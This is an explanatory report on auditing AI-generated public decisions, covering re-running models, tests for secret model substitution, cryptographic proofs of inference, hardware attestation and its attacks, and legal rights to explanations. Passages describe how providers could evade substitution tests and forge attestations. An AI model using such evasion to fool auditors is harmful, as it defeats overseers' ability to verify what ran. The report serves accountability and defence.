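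The researchers measured success by AUC ("area under the curve"), which is the probability that a random sample of text from a faulty set-up gets a worse score than a random sample from an honest one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. For 4-bit quantisation, the AUC exceeded 0.999 with 300 tokens, about the length of a one-page letter. A tribunal will worry more about false accusations, and the researchers also calculated a stricter version that allows at most 1% false alarms. On that measure, the most difficult of the three models scored 0.977 with 300 tokens and 1.000 with 1,000, so four letters would be better evidence than one. A wrong seed was easier to catch, with a perfect score on both measures at 300 tokens, so an official who quietly tried other seeds would run a serious risk of being caught.

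Detection was weaker when the honest runs for that model came from several types of equipment, because those runs differed enough from one another to hide small faults. A change of temperature from 1.0 to 1.1 gave an AUC of only 0.77 even with 10,000 tokens, and the stricter measure was no better than chance. When both sides used the same GPU type and software, a few thousand tokens were enough. The provider should therefore log its GPU type even if it logs none of Cankaya's other items.

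A more sensitive variant compares compressed copies of the model's internal values, and it detected 4-bit quantisation from two tokens. The provider has to save those values while the model runs. They also prove less about who wrote the text, because an official could write a refusal by hand, run the approved model over it, and save internal values that pass the check.

### Testing a service from outside

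A customer who can't see a provider's seeds can still check the model by sending it prompts. Gao and colleagues' test compares two sets of answers to the same prompts and estimates whether they plausibly came from the same model. With about ten answers per prompt, it detected a typical alteration 77% of the time. The test can be run without the weights if the first set was collected earlier from the same service. The agency could save a few hundred answers on the day it approves a language model and compare new answers with them every month.

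A provider is harder to catch if it sends only some requests to a cheaper model. TokenRhythm Technologies' *API-TAIL* (2026) presents a test for this. It first adjusts for legitimate differences in settings, which tend to shift all the answers together, and then counts individual answers that the advertised model would have been very unlikely to produce. An audit took 200 requests and cost less than 16 cents. When the substitute wrote 10% of the answers, the test had at least a 69% chance of detecting it in 13 of 16 trials with different models and settings. Older tests, including an adapted version of Gao and colleagues', detected nothing at that 10% level once the researchers had calibrated them to tolerate the same legitimate differences.

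In one trial, the substitute was the previous release of the same model, running on its developer's own platform. The new test never detected the substitute when it wrote 10% of the answers, and detected it only 7% of the time when it wrote 25%. A provider that wants to save money discreetly may well choose such a substitute. The test also requires the advertised model's weights, so it can't check a closed model.

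Outside tests are cheap enough to run every week, but they examine only the current service, so they can't establish which model wrote a particular letter last September. A provider that recognises the test questions can also answer those with the advertised model and use a different one for everything else. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which used Gao and colleagues' test on companies that resell access to well-known models, warns that passing doesn't certify that a company is supplying the model it advertises.

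### How many decisions to check

Suppose that 1% of the agency's decisions used the wrong model, and a checker repeats 300 chosen at random. The chance of finding at least one is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

Cankaya points out that the total number of decisions hardly matters here. A sample of 300 works as well for a platform's billion daily rankings as for 20,000 claims.

The result is very different if somebody used another model for a single claim. The chance that the sample includes it is

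300 ÷ 20,000 = 1.5%

With ten such claims, the chance of finding at least one is still only about 14%. If there were just one, the checker would have to repeat 19,000 of the 20,000 to have a 95% chance of finding it.

Political interference is more likely to affect only a few decisions. A minister who wants to punish one journalist needs to change only one, whereas a provider that wants to save money has to switch models for thousands of people. Random checks therefore protect well against cost-cutting and bugs but very poorly against the targeting of individuals.

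The benefits agency can repeat every decision. Rerunning its scores takes seconds. *API-TAIL*'s software needed about eight minutes on one GPU to examine 200 answers of up to 400 tokens, so the 400 refusal letters might take about 15 minutes, or longer if the claim files are long. A large platform can't repeat everything, but it can combine a random sample with a reference run for anyone who complains and extra checks on posts by candidates and journalists before an election. The checker should choose which decisions to rerun only after the operator has lodged its log head, because an operator that knows the sample in advance can make sure those decisions pass.

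Even a complete re-run does not detect targeting by falsifying the input data, which is easier. If an official had added a third move that never happened to the claimant's file, the archived model would give 0.81 again. With her two real moves, it would have given 0.66, and the agency would have paid her.

### When nobody can repeat the run

Providers withdraw old models, sometimes before appeals against the models' output have finished. The version identifier in the decision record then refers to a model nobody can run. The agency can archive its own scoring model. For the language model, the agency's contract should require the provider to keep each version runnable until the last possible appeal has finished, or to deposit a sealed copy with a third party. A model with 70 billion weights at two bytes each takes up 140 GB, which is easy to store.

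Old hardware and software may disappear too. In Cankaya's tests, a major update of one software library changed the model's internal values by 1% to 5%, so the archive needs the original libraries. GPUs are harder to keep for decades. Cankaya wrote a program that runs on an ordinary processor and imitates how four types of Nvidia GPU round numbers. Its results matched the GPUs' on every value compared. The program covers only one small model so far, but it could let a checker in 2050 rerun a model without a GPU from 2026.

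Closed models are harder to check because Token-DiFR needs the weights, and Karvonen and colleagues accept that outsiders can't use it on them. The provider could run the check itself with an auditor watching, or use one of the methods in the next section, which prove what ran without running the model again. Some providers give customers partial clues. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) notes that OpenAI offered a seed setting and a "system fingerprint" to help customers track changes, while warning that identical requests may get slightly different answers. The agency should store such a fingerprint with each letter, though it is only the provider's own claim.

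If the agency kept only hashes of the retrieved guidance and has since updated it, the reference run will fail even if the agency used the model it recorded. Storing the two passages avoids this problem when checking the letter. To check whether the search should have returned those passages, the agency would also need a copy of the whole document collection and the search software from that day.

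An agent that uses live tools must never repeat its actions during a check, because it might send the claimant a second refusal, and the tax database will have changed. The checker has to disconnect the tools and supply the recorded results. If the agent regenerates all its output, a rounding difference can lead to a slightly different query that has no recorded result. Token-DiFR avoids this by feeding the model the recorded queries and results in their original order. At each step, it only calculates how likely the model was to write what the log contains.

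## Proving which model ran with cryptography or secure hardware

A reference run needs the model's weights, which the company that supplies the letter-writing model may refuse to hand over. Ordinary logs can't replace a reference run. On Amazon Bedrock, a service that rents out language models, request logging is off until the customer turns it on. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* points out that even a full log shows only that a request took place, not which weights produced the response.

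A provider can give better evidence of which model ran without revealing the model's weights. It can attach a mathematical proof to the letter, or run the model on a processor that signs a statement about the software it is running.

### How an inference becomes a proof

Proof systems work with whole numbers, so the provider first has to get rid of the decimals. In the toy scoring model, multiplying the weights and the threshold by 100 gives 15, 18 and 75, and the claimant's score becomes

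3 × 15 + 2 × 18 = 81

The provider then publishes a commitment to the weights. In these systems, the commitment also lets the provider later prove the value of one formula computed from the weights without revealing the weights.

Most of the work in a neural network consists of multiplying matrices (tables of numbers), and each entry in the result is a sum of products like the one above. A protocol called sum-check lets someone verify such a sum without adding it up. The provider draws a straight line through the two weights, w(x) = 15 + 3x, which gives 15 at x = 0 and 18 at x = 1. It does the same for the inputs with a(x) = 3 − x, which gives 3 and 2. Multiplying the lines gives

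g(x) = w(x) × a(x) = 45 − 6x − 3x²

The check then runs as follows:

1. The provider claims that the score is 81 and sends g.
2. The checker confirms that g(0) + g(1) = 45 + 36 = 81.
3. The checker picks a random number, say 10, and computes g(10) = −315.
4. The provider uses the commitment to prove that w(10) = 45.
5. The checker computes a(10) = −7 from the inputs and confirms that 45 × (−7) = −315.

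A provider that wanted to claim 72 would have to send a different g. Two different formulas of this kind agree at two points at most, so if the checker picks one of two billion numbers at random, the false claim has at most a one in a billion chance of passing. Real systems pick from far larger ranges.

Sum-check is slower than adding up two products by hand, but each round halves the number of terms, so a sum of a million products takes only 20 rounds. In a zero-knowledge version, the provider also masks g with random numbers, because anyone who knows the inputs could otherwise work out the weights from g.

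Provers, the programs that make the proofs, use lookup tables for steps that are not sums of products, such as the threshold check and some of the functions inside a language model. To show that 81 is at least 75, the prover shows that the difference, 6, appears in a table of the numbers from 0 to 100. For a curved function, the table lists every permitted input with its rounded output. *NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) used tables of 65,536 rows and found no measurable loss in the quality of the model's predictions.

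Finally, the software replaces the checker's random numbers with hashes of everything the provider has sent so far. The provider can then make the whole proof alone, and the agency can store it with the decision record for anyone to check years later.

### What the proof covers

Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, writes the statement as

y = F(W, x, r)

where y is the output, W the committed weights, x the prompt, r the random seed and F the exact whole-number calculation. A valid proof establishes that this letter follows from those weights, that prompt and that seed.

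A proof does not establish that the weights are fair, that anyone tested them, or that the claim file is true. Like a reference run, it would not expose an invented house move in the claimant's file or an instruction in the prompt template to be vague. Wang notes that a zero-knowledge proof hides the weights, and optionally the prompt, only from the people who check it, so the provider still sees the whole prompt.

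The exact statement proved varies between systems, so a buyer has to read the details. FlashProve, a prototype released with Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026), keeps the model's weights secret. By default, each proof checks only one token. According to Solberg, an optional setting covers the whole reply but applies a looser test than "the most likely token". FlashProve doesn't check random sampling. It also doesn't detect when somebody has cut a reply short, so a refusal letter could lose a final paragraph explaining the right to appeal and still verify.

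Sable's proofs cover every token, the sampling and the point at which the model stopped, but they are not zero-knowledge. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would leak a closed model's weights. At 400 refusals a day, the agency would reach that number in 50 days, so Sable is suitable only if the weights are already public or the auditors are allowed to see them.

F also differs from the calculation that most providers run. Solberg's whole-number version of Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model with 32 billion weights, picked the same next token as the original at only 86.3% of positions in a standard text collection. Over a 300-token letter the two versions would almost certainly diverge. To prove its letters afterwards, a provider therefore has to write them with the whole-number version instead of its usual software. The loss of quality looks tolerable. On two newer models, the whole-number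 versions scored within two percentage points of the originals in tests of general knowledge and school mathematics.

### What proofs cost

Making a proof takes far more computation than running the model. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, explain that AI chips are built for fast, imprecise arithmetic, while proof systems need exact numbers, in some cases 256 bits wide. The prover must also account for every intermediate value, not only the output. For a text of 16,384 tokens, Sable commits to about 600 billion numbers.

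The table shows how speeds have changed. The rates for zkLLM and zkGPT come from timings that Xia and colleagues collected. They warn that such figures are not directly comparable because the systems differ in hardware, security level and text length.

| System | Model and number of weights | Hardware | Tokens proved per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | 13 billion | One A100 GPU | 2.6 |
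| zkGPT (2025) | GPT-2, 124 million | CPU server | about 1.5 |
| DeepProve (2026) | Gemma 3, 270 million | CPU server | 1.4 |
| zkAgent (2026) | GPT-2, 124 million | CPU server | 2.5 |
| Attestable (August 2026) | Gemma 4, 31 billion | One H100 GPU | 53 |
| FlashProve (November 2026) | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion | One H100 GPU | 110 |
| Sable (November 2026) | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | One RTX PRO 6000 GPU | 44 |

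zkLLM is now history, but it was the first to reach models of this size, at just under 15 minutes for one pass over 2,048 tokens. Qu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *zkGPT*, proved an inference of the much smaller GPT-2 in under 25 seconds without a GPU.

Neither covered a whole generated answer. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) did, at 174 tokens a minute for GPT-2 and 86 for Gemma 3. Checking the proof took 1 to 3.7 seconds. Spreading the work over several machines raised the rate to 1,855 tokens a minute. The proof in *zkAgent* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) covers an agent's whole transcript, including its tool calls. Each tool result comes with its own proof that a particular server sent it or a particular program computed it. For the benefits agency, this could show that the tax database returned the income quoted in the letter.

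*Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) compares three sizes of GPT-2 on fixed hardware, which isolates the effect of model size. With 32 processor threads and 16 tokens of text, it reports 104 seconds for the small version, 222 for the medium and 526 for the large. The large version has about six times as many weights as the small one and took five times as long.

On that trend, a CPU server would need hours for a short text from a model with tens of billions of weights. GPUs and better software have since shortened proving times. Solberg calculates that Sable is 40 to 64 times faster per weight and token than zkLLM, though part of the gain comes from a newer GPU. FlashProve's figure of 400 billion weights somewhat overstates the scale of its work, because Llama 4 Maverick uses only about 17 billion of them for any one token and the prover's work depends on that smaller number. Even so, FlashProve is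 far faster than its one predecessor, which needed 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from this model, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*. FlashProve proves 1,000 tokens in about nine seconds when it handles requests in large batches, but a single request runs at only 17 tokens a second, according to Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*.

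Attestable, an Israeli start-up, published its figure in August 2026, the same week it announced $20 million of funding. Its launch post said the company had made zero-knowledge proofs practical, which "was considered impossible". noze found that its technical post was more modest and called the benchmarks "alpha results". The company did not name its proof system or publish anything that would let outsiders repeat the test. The speed is believable, since FlashProve and Sable reached the same range three months later with public code. But a tribunal should not accept a proof if nobody outside the company can examine the method behind it.

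### The agency's bill

Suppose the agency wrote to all 20,000 claimants a day, with 300 tokens in each letter. At DeepProve's rate for Gemma 3, the proofs would take

20,000 × 300 ÷ 86 ≈ 69,800 minutes

A day has 1,440 minutes, so about 48 such provers would have to run around the clock. Proving the 400 refusals alone would take one prover 23 hours. DeepProve used the 270-million-weight version of Gemma 3, which is a very small model to trust with a legal letter.

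Six months later, the same job would take much less compute. At FlashProve's speed, one H100 would get through the 6 million tokens in about 15 hours. Neither estimate includes the prompts, which may be much longer than the letters. FlashProve accepts at most 1,024 tokens per request, including the prompt, and a claim file with two passages of guidance could easily exceed that.

Sable can handle a long prompt. It proved a sequence of 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds, at a cost of 6.4 cents. Proving a day's 400 refusals would cost about $26 and take just over ten hours on one GPU. Storage is a bigger problem, because each proof takes up 135 mebibytes. A day's refusals would need about 57 GB, more than five times the size of the agency's entire 180-day log. FlashProve's proofs are smaller, at about 19 MB each, and take 17 seconds to check on an ordinary processor, according to Pogorelec (2026),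 in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*.

The agency doesn't need a proof for every letter. A whole-number calculation gives the same result every time, so the provider can make the proof months later from the recorded prompt and seed, as long as it published the commitment beforehand and still has the weights. If one refusal in ten is appealed, proving only those would cost $2.56 a day at Sable's price. Proofs that take a minute or more would be a poor fit for live chat, but they are fast enough for a benefits appeal, which lasts months.

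### Proofs for a small scoring model

The scoring model is a much easier case. noze cites a measurement of 0.6 seconds to prove one run of a small neural network, about 75 times as long as the run itself. At that rate, one computer could prove all 20,000 daily scores in under three and a half hours. noze also cites 2.2 seconds on a single processor core for an image classifier with 15 million weights, which is far larger than a fraud model with a few dozen inputs would be. Even at that rate, the daily scores would take about 12 hours. The 2.2-second figure deserves some caution because it comes from a preprint that does not describe its experimental set-up.

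These proofs are useful when the checker is a journalist or a claimants' charity, because the agency can't lawfully give them 20,000 claim files. An auditor who is allowed to see the weights and the claims doesn't need a proof, because a laptop can recompute the scores in seconds.

Proofs of training are still much further from practical use. Xia and colleagues put the time needed to prove one step of fine-tuning (adapting an existing model with new data) at two to four minutes for models of 3 to 13 billion weights, about a thousand times as long as the step itself, and a training run has many steps. For now, the provider's log will have to serve as the evidence that the agency's weights came from the registered claims data.

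### Checking random paths

Most of the cost comes from proving every step. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, check only a few steps and cut the provider's extra work from minutes to milliseconds. Their method relies on the execution trace, which is the list of all the internal values a network computes on its way from input to output:

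1. The provider commits to the whole trace with a Merkle tree, and has already committed to the weights.
2. The checker picks one output value at random.
3. The provider reveals that value, the values in the previous layer that fed into it, and the weights that connect them.
4. The checker repeats this one small calculation and compares.
5. The checker picks one of the values from the previous layer and continues in the same way until the path reaches the input.

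Two models' traces often look alike in the early layers and separate only near the end, so checking isolated values would often miss a substitution. Following a path through the trace ties the output to an input that the provider can't change.

The guarantee is weaker than that of a full proof. Anchuri and colleagues argue for security only against a provider that used a substantially different model. Their test caught the traces they forged in several ways, such as by swapping the scores of the output tokens, but they only conjecture that it would catch cleverer forgeries. If a forged trace failed on only 1% of paths, the checker would need to test about 300 paths for a 95% chance of detecting it. The method also reveals some of the weights and internal values, which a closed provider might show to an auditor under a confidentiality agreement but is unlikely to disclose to the public.

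The provider must commit before it learns which paths the checker will open. If the provider's own software derives the choice from a hash of the commitment, the provider can change an irrelevant detail and try again until the selected paths miss the false part. An ombudsman can prevent this by publishing the random number that selects the paths only after the provider has lodged its commitment. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), whose method makes cryptographic proofs for sampled layers, includes tests of repeated attempts of this kind. The method has run once on a Llama model with 70 billion weights.

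Checking random paths would be a sensible routine test for the benefits agency to run on a provider that might switch models to save money, but it gives much less convincing evidence about one contested letter.

### Two servers and a referee

Another way to avoid full proofs is to have two servers run the same inference. If their answers match, the checker accepts the result. If they differ, a referee finds out which server is wrong without repeating the whole calculation.

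Suppose the inference has 1,024 steps. The referee asks both servers for a hash of their internal values after step 512. If the hashes match, the disagreement began later, and the referee asks about step 768. If they differ, it began earlier, and the referee asks about step 256. After ten rounds only one step is left, and the referee computes it. A trillion steps would take 40 rounds. Anchuri and colleagues describe a protocol of this kind for neural networks.

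Both servers need the weights, and their results must match to the last bit, or harmless rounding differences would trigger disputes. At least one server must also be honest. If the same provider runs both, they can return the same false answer, and the referee will never be called in. The audit office would be a good choice to run the second server if the provider agreed to deposit a copy of the weights there.

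Xia and colleagues also note that one person can't verify the result alone afterwards. This limitation matters for appeals because the claimant's lawyer would have to trust whoever ran the two servers, whereas she could check a stored proof on her own computer.

### Letting the processor testify

Hardware attestation means that a processor signs a statement about the software it is running. It works through a chain of signatures:

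1. The chip maker puts a secret key into each processor and signs a certificate for the matching public key.
2. When the server starts, the processor hashes each piece of software before running it. The combined result is called the measurement.
3. The measured software loads the model, hashes the weights and creates a new signing key in protected memory.
4. The processor signs a report with the measurement, the hash of the weights, the new public key and a fresh random number from the checker.
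5. The checker follows the certificates back to the chip maker and compares the measurement with that of the approved software.
6. From then on, the software signs each letter together with hashes of its prompt and settings.

The third step is easy to forget, but without it the report covers only the software and proves that an approved program ran, when that program could have loaded any weights. Language models also run on GPUs, which need their own protected mode and report.

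Hardware attestation adds by far the least overhead to live decisions. The model usually runs only a few per cent slower, and each letter needs only a signature's worth of extra data. The method is already in use. noze describes Google's Private AI Compute, which gives a server its credentials only after checking the server's attestation against Google's internal reference values. A lawyer checking a benefits letter this way would also need the reference values for the system that produced it, along with a public description of the software they represent.

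The checker has to trust that the chip maker designed the processor properly and kept its signing keys safe. Someone must also have reviewed the measured software, because software with a bug still gets a valid signature. The hardest condition to meet is that nobody has tampered with the machine.

### Attacks and flaws

In October 2025, university researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that recovered secret keys from recent Intel and AMD processors using less than $1,000 of equipment. The keys let them forge attestations, including attestations for work on Nvidia GPUs. The attack required physical access to the server. The manufacturers replied that these products are not meant to stop physical attacks. Nvidia's description of the H100's protected mode, as quoted by noze, excludes "sophisticated physical attacks".

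Attestation may reasonably satisfy a customer who fears hackers, but it is weak evidence for an audit, because the provider is the party under suspicion and either owns the servers or rents them from a company it pays. An agency that relies on attestation should require the servers to be in a data centre controlled by someone independent of the provider, and should still occasionally ask for a cryptographic proof or a reference run.

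Other weaknesses need no physical access. In January 2026 researchers published StackWarp, an attack on AMD's protected mode that someone who controls the server's software could carry out. AMD had fixes ready. The agency should therefore log the whole attestation report, which includes the version of the processor's internal software, so that an auditor can check years later whether the machine had the fix on the day of the decision.

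Proof systems have had flaws too, mostly in how people build them. In January 2025, three cryptographers showed that a standard way of replacing the checker's random numbers with hashes can let a cheat prove a false statement, if the cheat also designs the program the statement is about. *Azkaban* (Baluta, 2026) found that earlier zero-knowledge systems for certifying properties of a network, such as fairness, had overlooked rounding errors, so a false claim could receive a valid certificate. Baluta's replacement tracks these errors.

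A subtler danger arises because proof systems calculate with remainders after division by a large prime number. If the prime were 101, the numbers 81 and 182 would leave the same remainder, so a carelessly designed system would let a provider pass one off as the other. Solberg proves that the values at each step in Sable stay small enough to prevent this.

To address such risks, Anthropic proved FlashProve's main guarantees in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. The release includes a slow reference checker in Lean and a fast one for daily use. Pogorelec reports that the team does not promise that its paper, Lean proofs and working code all describe the same system, and that people still have to compare them by hand. In a disputed case, running the slow checker as well would be worth the extra time.

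If somebody finds a bug in a proof checker, the agency can run the repaired version on its stored proofs or ask the provider for new ones from the archived weights. It has no such remedy if somebody extracts a processor's key, because every report signed with that key becomes doubtful and there is nothing left to recheck. Stored proofs can also become unreliable over time. NanoZK relies on mathematics that a large quantum computer could break, whereas FlashProve and Sable use hashes. A timestamp from before the break would protect an old proof, just as it protects an old signature.

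### Choosing a method

Combining methods makes more sense for the benefits agency than relying on one. It can rerun all the scores itself, require attestation for every letter, and have the provider supply full proofs for the letters that claimants appeal against. The costs below are for work like the agency's, and the range for full proofs comes from Sable and FlashProve.

| Method | What it establishes | Cost | Whom the checker has to trust | Suitable use |
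|---|---|---|---|---|
| Re-running the model | The archived model gives the recorded output, exactly or within rounding | About one extra run | Nobody else, if the checker has the weights and the equipment | Scoring models, open-weight models and deposited copies |
| Full proof | The committed weights, prompt and seed give this output | About 40 to 95 times the normal computing | The mathematics and the people who reviewed the checking software | Appeals over letters from a closed model |
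| Random paths | The output did not come from a substantially different model | Milliseconds of extra work per run | The conjecture that nobody can forge a convincing trace | Routine checks for cheaper substitutes |
| Two servers and a referee | Which of two conflicting answers is correct | Two runs, plus a short dispute if they differ | At least one of the two servers, and the referee | Bodies with opposed interests that both hold the weights |
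| Hardware attestation | Approved software ran with these weights on a genuine chip | Usually a few per cent | The chip maker, the software's reviewers and everyone with access to the machine | Every live decision, together with occasional checks by another method |

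## Finding out why a learned model decided as it did

Suppose all the checks described so far succeed. The witnesses confirm the log, and a re-run shows that the archived weights turned three moves and £200 of excess rent into a score of 0.81. The claimant's lawyer now knows what happened, but a tribunal wants to know on what ground the agency refused housing support. She can't read that ground from the weights, so she has no rule to compare with the law.

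In the toy model she can see that each move adds 0.15 to her score. It does so because investigators found fraud more often among earlier claimants who had moved a lot, which is a fact about other people. A real fraud model is harder to read because it combines dozens of inputs, and a move may raise one person's score sharply while leaving another's unchanged. Several methods are meant to recover something like a reason from such a model, and the law determines how good that reason has to be.

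### What the law asks for

In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment had rated her a poor risk. Yet the assessor, Dun & Bradstreet, sent her a score that suggested very good credit, and told her it had weighted certain data about her equally. The EU Court of Justice ruled on her case in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the main judgment on explanations under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR).

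Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. The Court of Justice read this as a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the person's data. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step satisfies this right, because neither is concise and intelligible. A national court may find it sufficient to tell the person how far a change in their data would have changed the result. A company that claims trade secrecy must show the material to the regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see.

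The words "actually applied" matter for the benefits agency. The Austrian customer received an explanation, but it did not match the assessment that kept her from getting the contract. A plausible reason from a language model that never saw the scoring calculation has the same defect.

This right covers only decisions based solely on automated processing, so the agency will argue that its caseworker made the decision. The same court held earlier, in *SCHUFA* (2023), that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. The log shows that the caseworker approved the draft 13 seconds after opening it, which should help the claimant argue that her fraud score was also an automated decision.

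Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of decisions that a deployer takes "on the basis of the output" of most high-risk systems, even if a human approves the decision (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*). The affected person can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. The article applies only where other EU law doesn't already give this right, and it doesn't define "meaningful". *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the consumer federation BEUC, argues that the explanation must enable people to challenge the decision, which seems the only reading that makes the right useful.

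Administrative law adds a duty to give reasons, which varies by country. English law has no general duty, but statutes and fairness often require reasons. In a 2004 planning case, *South Bucks v Porter*, the House of Lords held that reasons must let the reader understand why the authority decided the main disputed issues as it did. Since 2016 French law has entitled people to learn, on request, how an algorithm contributed to an administrative decision and what weight its parameters had in their own case, even if an official made the final choice. American lenders must state specific reasons for refusing credit and may not simply tell applicants that they missed a qualifying score. The letter telling the claimant that their circumstances "do not match the information we hold" would probably fail all these tests.

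### Dividing the score among the facts

Feature attribution gives each input a share of the score. The best-known version uses Shapley values, which the economist Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide a group's winnings among its members. Suppose the agency has a more realistic scoring model, in which frequent moves and high rent reinforce each other. An auditor runs it four times, replacing one or both of the claimant's facts with those of an average claimant:

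| Moves | Rent | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Average | Average | 0.20 |
| Three | Average | 0.40 |
| Average | £200 above average | 0.35 |
| Three | £200 above average | 0.81 |

If the auditor adds the moves first, they raise the score by 0.20. If he adds them after the rent, they raise it by 0.46. The Shapley value is the average over both orders:

Moves: (0.20 + 0.46) ÷ 2 = 0.33

Rent: (0.15 + 0.41) ÷ 2 = 0.28

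The two shares add up to 0.61, which is exactly the gap between the claimant's score and the average claimant's.

The result depends on whom the auditor compares her with. If the comparison group is people in temporary accommodation who have also moved three times but pay average rent, the starting score is 0.40, the moves contribute nothing and the rent contributes 0.41. Both calculations are correct, so an agency that wants to play down the moves can choose the second.

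The number of runs also doubles with each extra input. A model with 40 inputs would need about a trillion runs, so the software estimates the shares from a sample of them. Many runs use combinations of facts that no real claimant has, and the model's scores for them may mean little.

### Changing one fact and running the model again

A counterfactual explanation identifies a change that would have led to a different result, the kind of information the Court of Justice suggested might be enough. Under the original toy model, with its threshold of 0.75, the claimant has at least two. She would have scored 0.66 with two moves, or 0.72 with £150 of excess rent. Both are true, so the agency could print whichever sounds better. Neither is useful as advice, because the council moved her and she can't undo that, but the first would be useful in an appeal.

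The method is most useful when the law forbids a particular reason. Suppose the agency uses a second model for childcare support, with 40 inputs and a threshold of 0.70. The model gives a father's claim a score of 0.81, so the agency refuses it. His lawyer has the archived model rerun on his recorded file with only the nationality field changed, from a foreign nationality to the country's own. The score falls to 0.62, so the agency would have paid him.

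The scoring model always gives the same output for the same input, so these two runs prove that the recorded nationality made the difference in this file. The lawyer doesn't need statistics or any theory of how the model works. The runs don't prove that anyone intended this, or that nationality affected other claims. But the agency would now have to justify the difference, which puts the father in a much better position than arguing about a score. In a real case, the Dutch tax authority used nationality as a risk indicator in its childcare benefits system, and the country's data protection regulator fined it for this in 2021.

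The test is much weaker in the other direction. If most people in the father's postcode are foreign nationals, a model can learn nearly the same pattern from the postcode. The table shows three possible models that all give him 0.81.

| What the model learned to use | Change nationality only | Change postcode only | Change both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nationality | 0.62 | 0.81 | 0.62 |
| Some of each | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.62 |
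| Postcode | 0.81 | 0.62 | 0.62 |

Changing his nationality alone reverses the decision only with the first model. With the second, neither change by itself brings his score below 0.70, so a lawyer who tested one field at a time would conclude that neither field had determined the outcome. With the third, the agency can truthfully tell the tribunal that its model ignores nationality.

Changing the postcode doesn't show whether the model treats foreign nationals worse either, because a postcode also carries information about rents, schools and past investigations. To find that out, an auditor has to compare results across many people, which the next section covers. An edited file can also describe somebody who couldn't exist, such as a citizen with a residence permit number, and the model's response to that file is poor evidence of how it treats real people.

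Counterfactuals work on language models too, but each version of the prompt needs many runs because the output varies. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, built an automated investigator that edits a prompt, collects 30 new responses and counts how often a behaviour recurs. In one case, a model asked to explain a computer program misstated the range of a random number in 26 of 30 responses. After the investigator renamed the program's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30.

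A full investigation, with 5 to 15 such experiments, cost $1 to $2. If 40 claimants appeal each day, the agency could investigate every contested letter for at most $80 a day. The researchers warn that the investigator's written conclusions are often partly wrong, so a tribunal should rely on the measured changes and treat those conclusions as hypotheses.

### Tracing the score to old cases

A claimant might also want to know which training data led the model to give higher scores to people who move. Training-data attribution is used to look for the past cases that raised her score. The direct method is to remove some cases, retrain the model and compare her scores with and without them.

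Suppose that two years ago investigators checked nearly everyone for fraud in one district with a lot of temporary housing, and found more of it than in districts where they checked hardly anyone. The auditor retrains the model without that district's claims, and the claimant's score drops from 0.81 to 0.70, below the threshold of 0.75. This is good evidence, which no test of her file alone could have provided, that the agency's own choice of where to look contributed to her refusal.

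Removing one case at a time would be far less useful than removing one district at a time. At a minute per training run, removing each of 200,000 old claims in turn would take about 139 days, and most removals would change almost nothing. Doing the same for fifty districts would take 50 minutes. The auditor should also retrain several times on the full data, because many training procedures involve chance and the score might move by a few hundredths even with no data removed.

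Retraining a large language model for an appeal is impractical, so engineers use approximations called influence functions, which estimate how the model's output would change if a training example had been given slightly more or less weight in training. Basu, Pope and Feizi found in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2021) that these estimates can be badly wrong for deep networks. When a model has written a letter, the method may suggest where a phrase came from, but it's weak evidence in a dispute. The method also requires the training data, which a provider may refuse to share or may have deleted.

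### Looking inside the model

Interpretability researchers study the parts of a network directly. A neuron in a language model is a unit that computes one number from its inputs and adds a corresponding amount to the model's running calculation. If researchers could say what each neuron does, they might trace how the model produced a refusal letter, from the prompt to the final word.

For years most interpretability researchers thought that neurons mixed too many unrelated ideas to be useful for tracing a model's computation, so they trained a second model to separate the ideas first. Work in 2026 has challenged that view. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that tracing a model's computation required no more neurons than learned features. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, goes further and argues that most neurons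 are understandable as they are. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts to the output at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

An explanation of a model's decision may be long even if each part of the model is understandable. Cammarata's colleagues published supporting measurements in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). In the one model they used for this test, keeping only the strongest 320 of 4,096 neurons in each active part of a layer made its predictions 2.9% worse by the usual measure. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 models. Larger models needed more neurons for each token, though a smaller share of their total. The largest model in Google's Gemma 3 family needed about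 twenty times as many as the smallest. A 300-token letter from a large model would therefore involve a huge number of small contributions, and somebody would have to decide which ones to tell the tribunal about.

A more practical test of such tools is whether they help anyone predict what the model will do. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen and colleagues gave an AI agent a transcript and a proposed edit to the prompt, and asked whether the edit would change the model's behaviour. Giving the agent any of three tools for reading the model's internal values did not make it more accurate. The tools often detected both the edited concept and the behaviour, but hardly ever the link between them. One tool's output explicitly stated that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the edits that had an effect.

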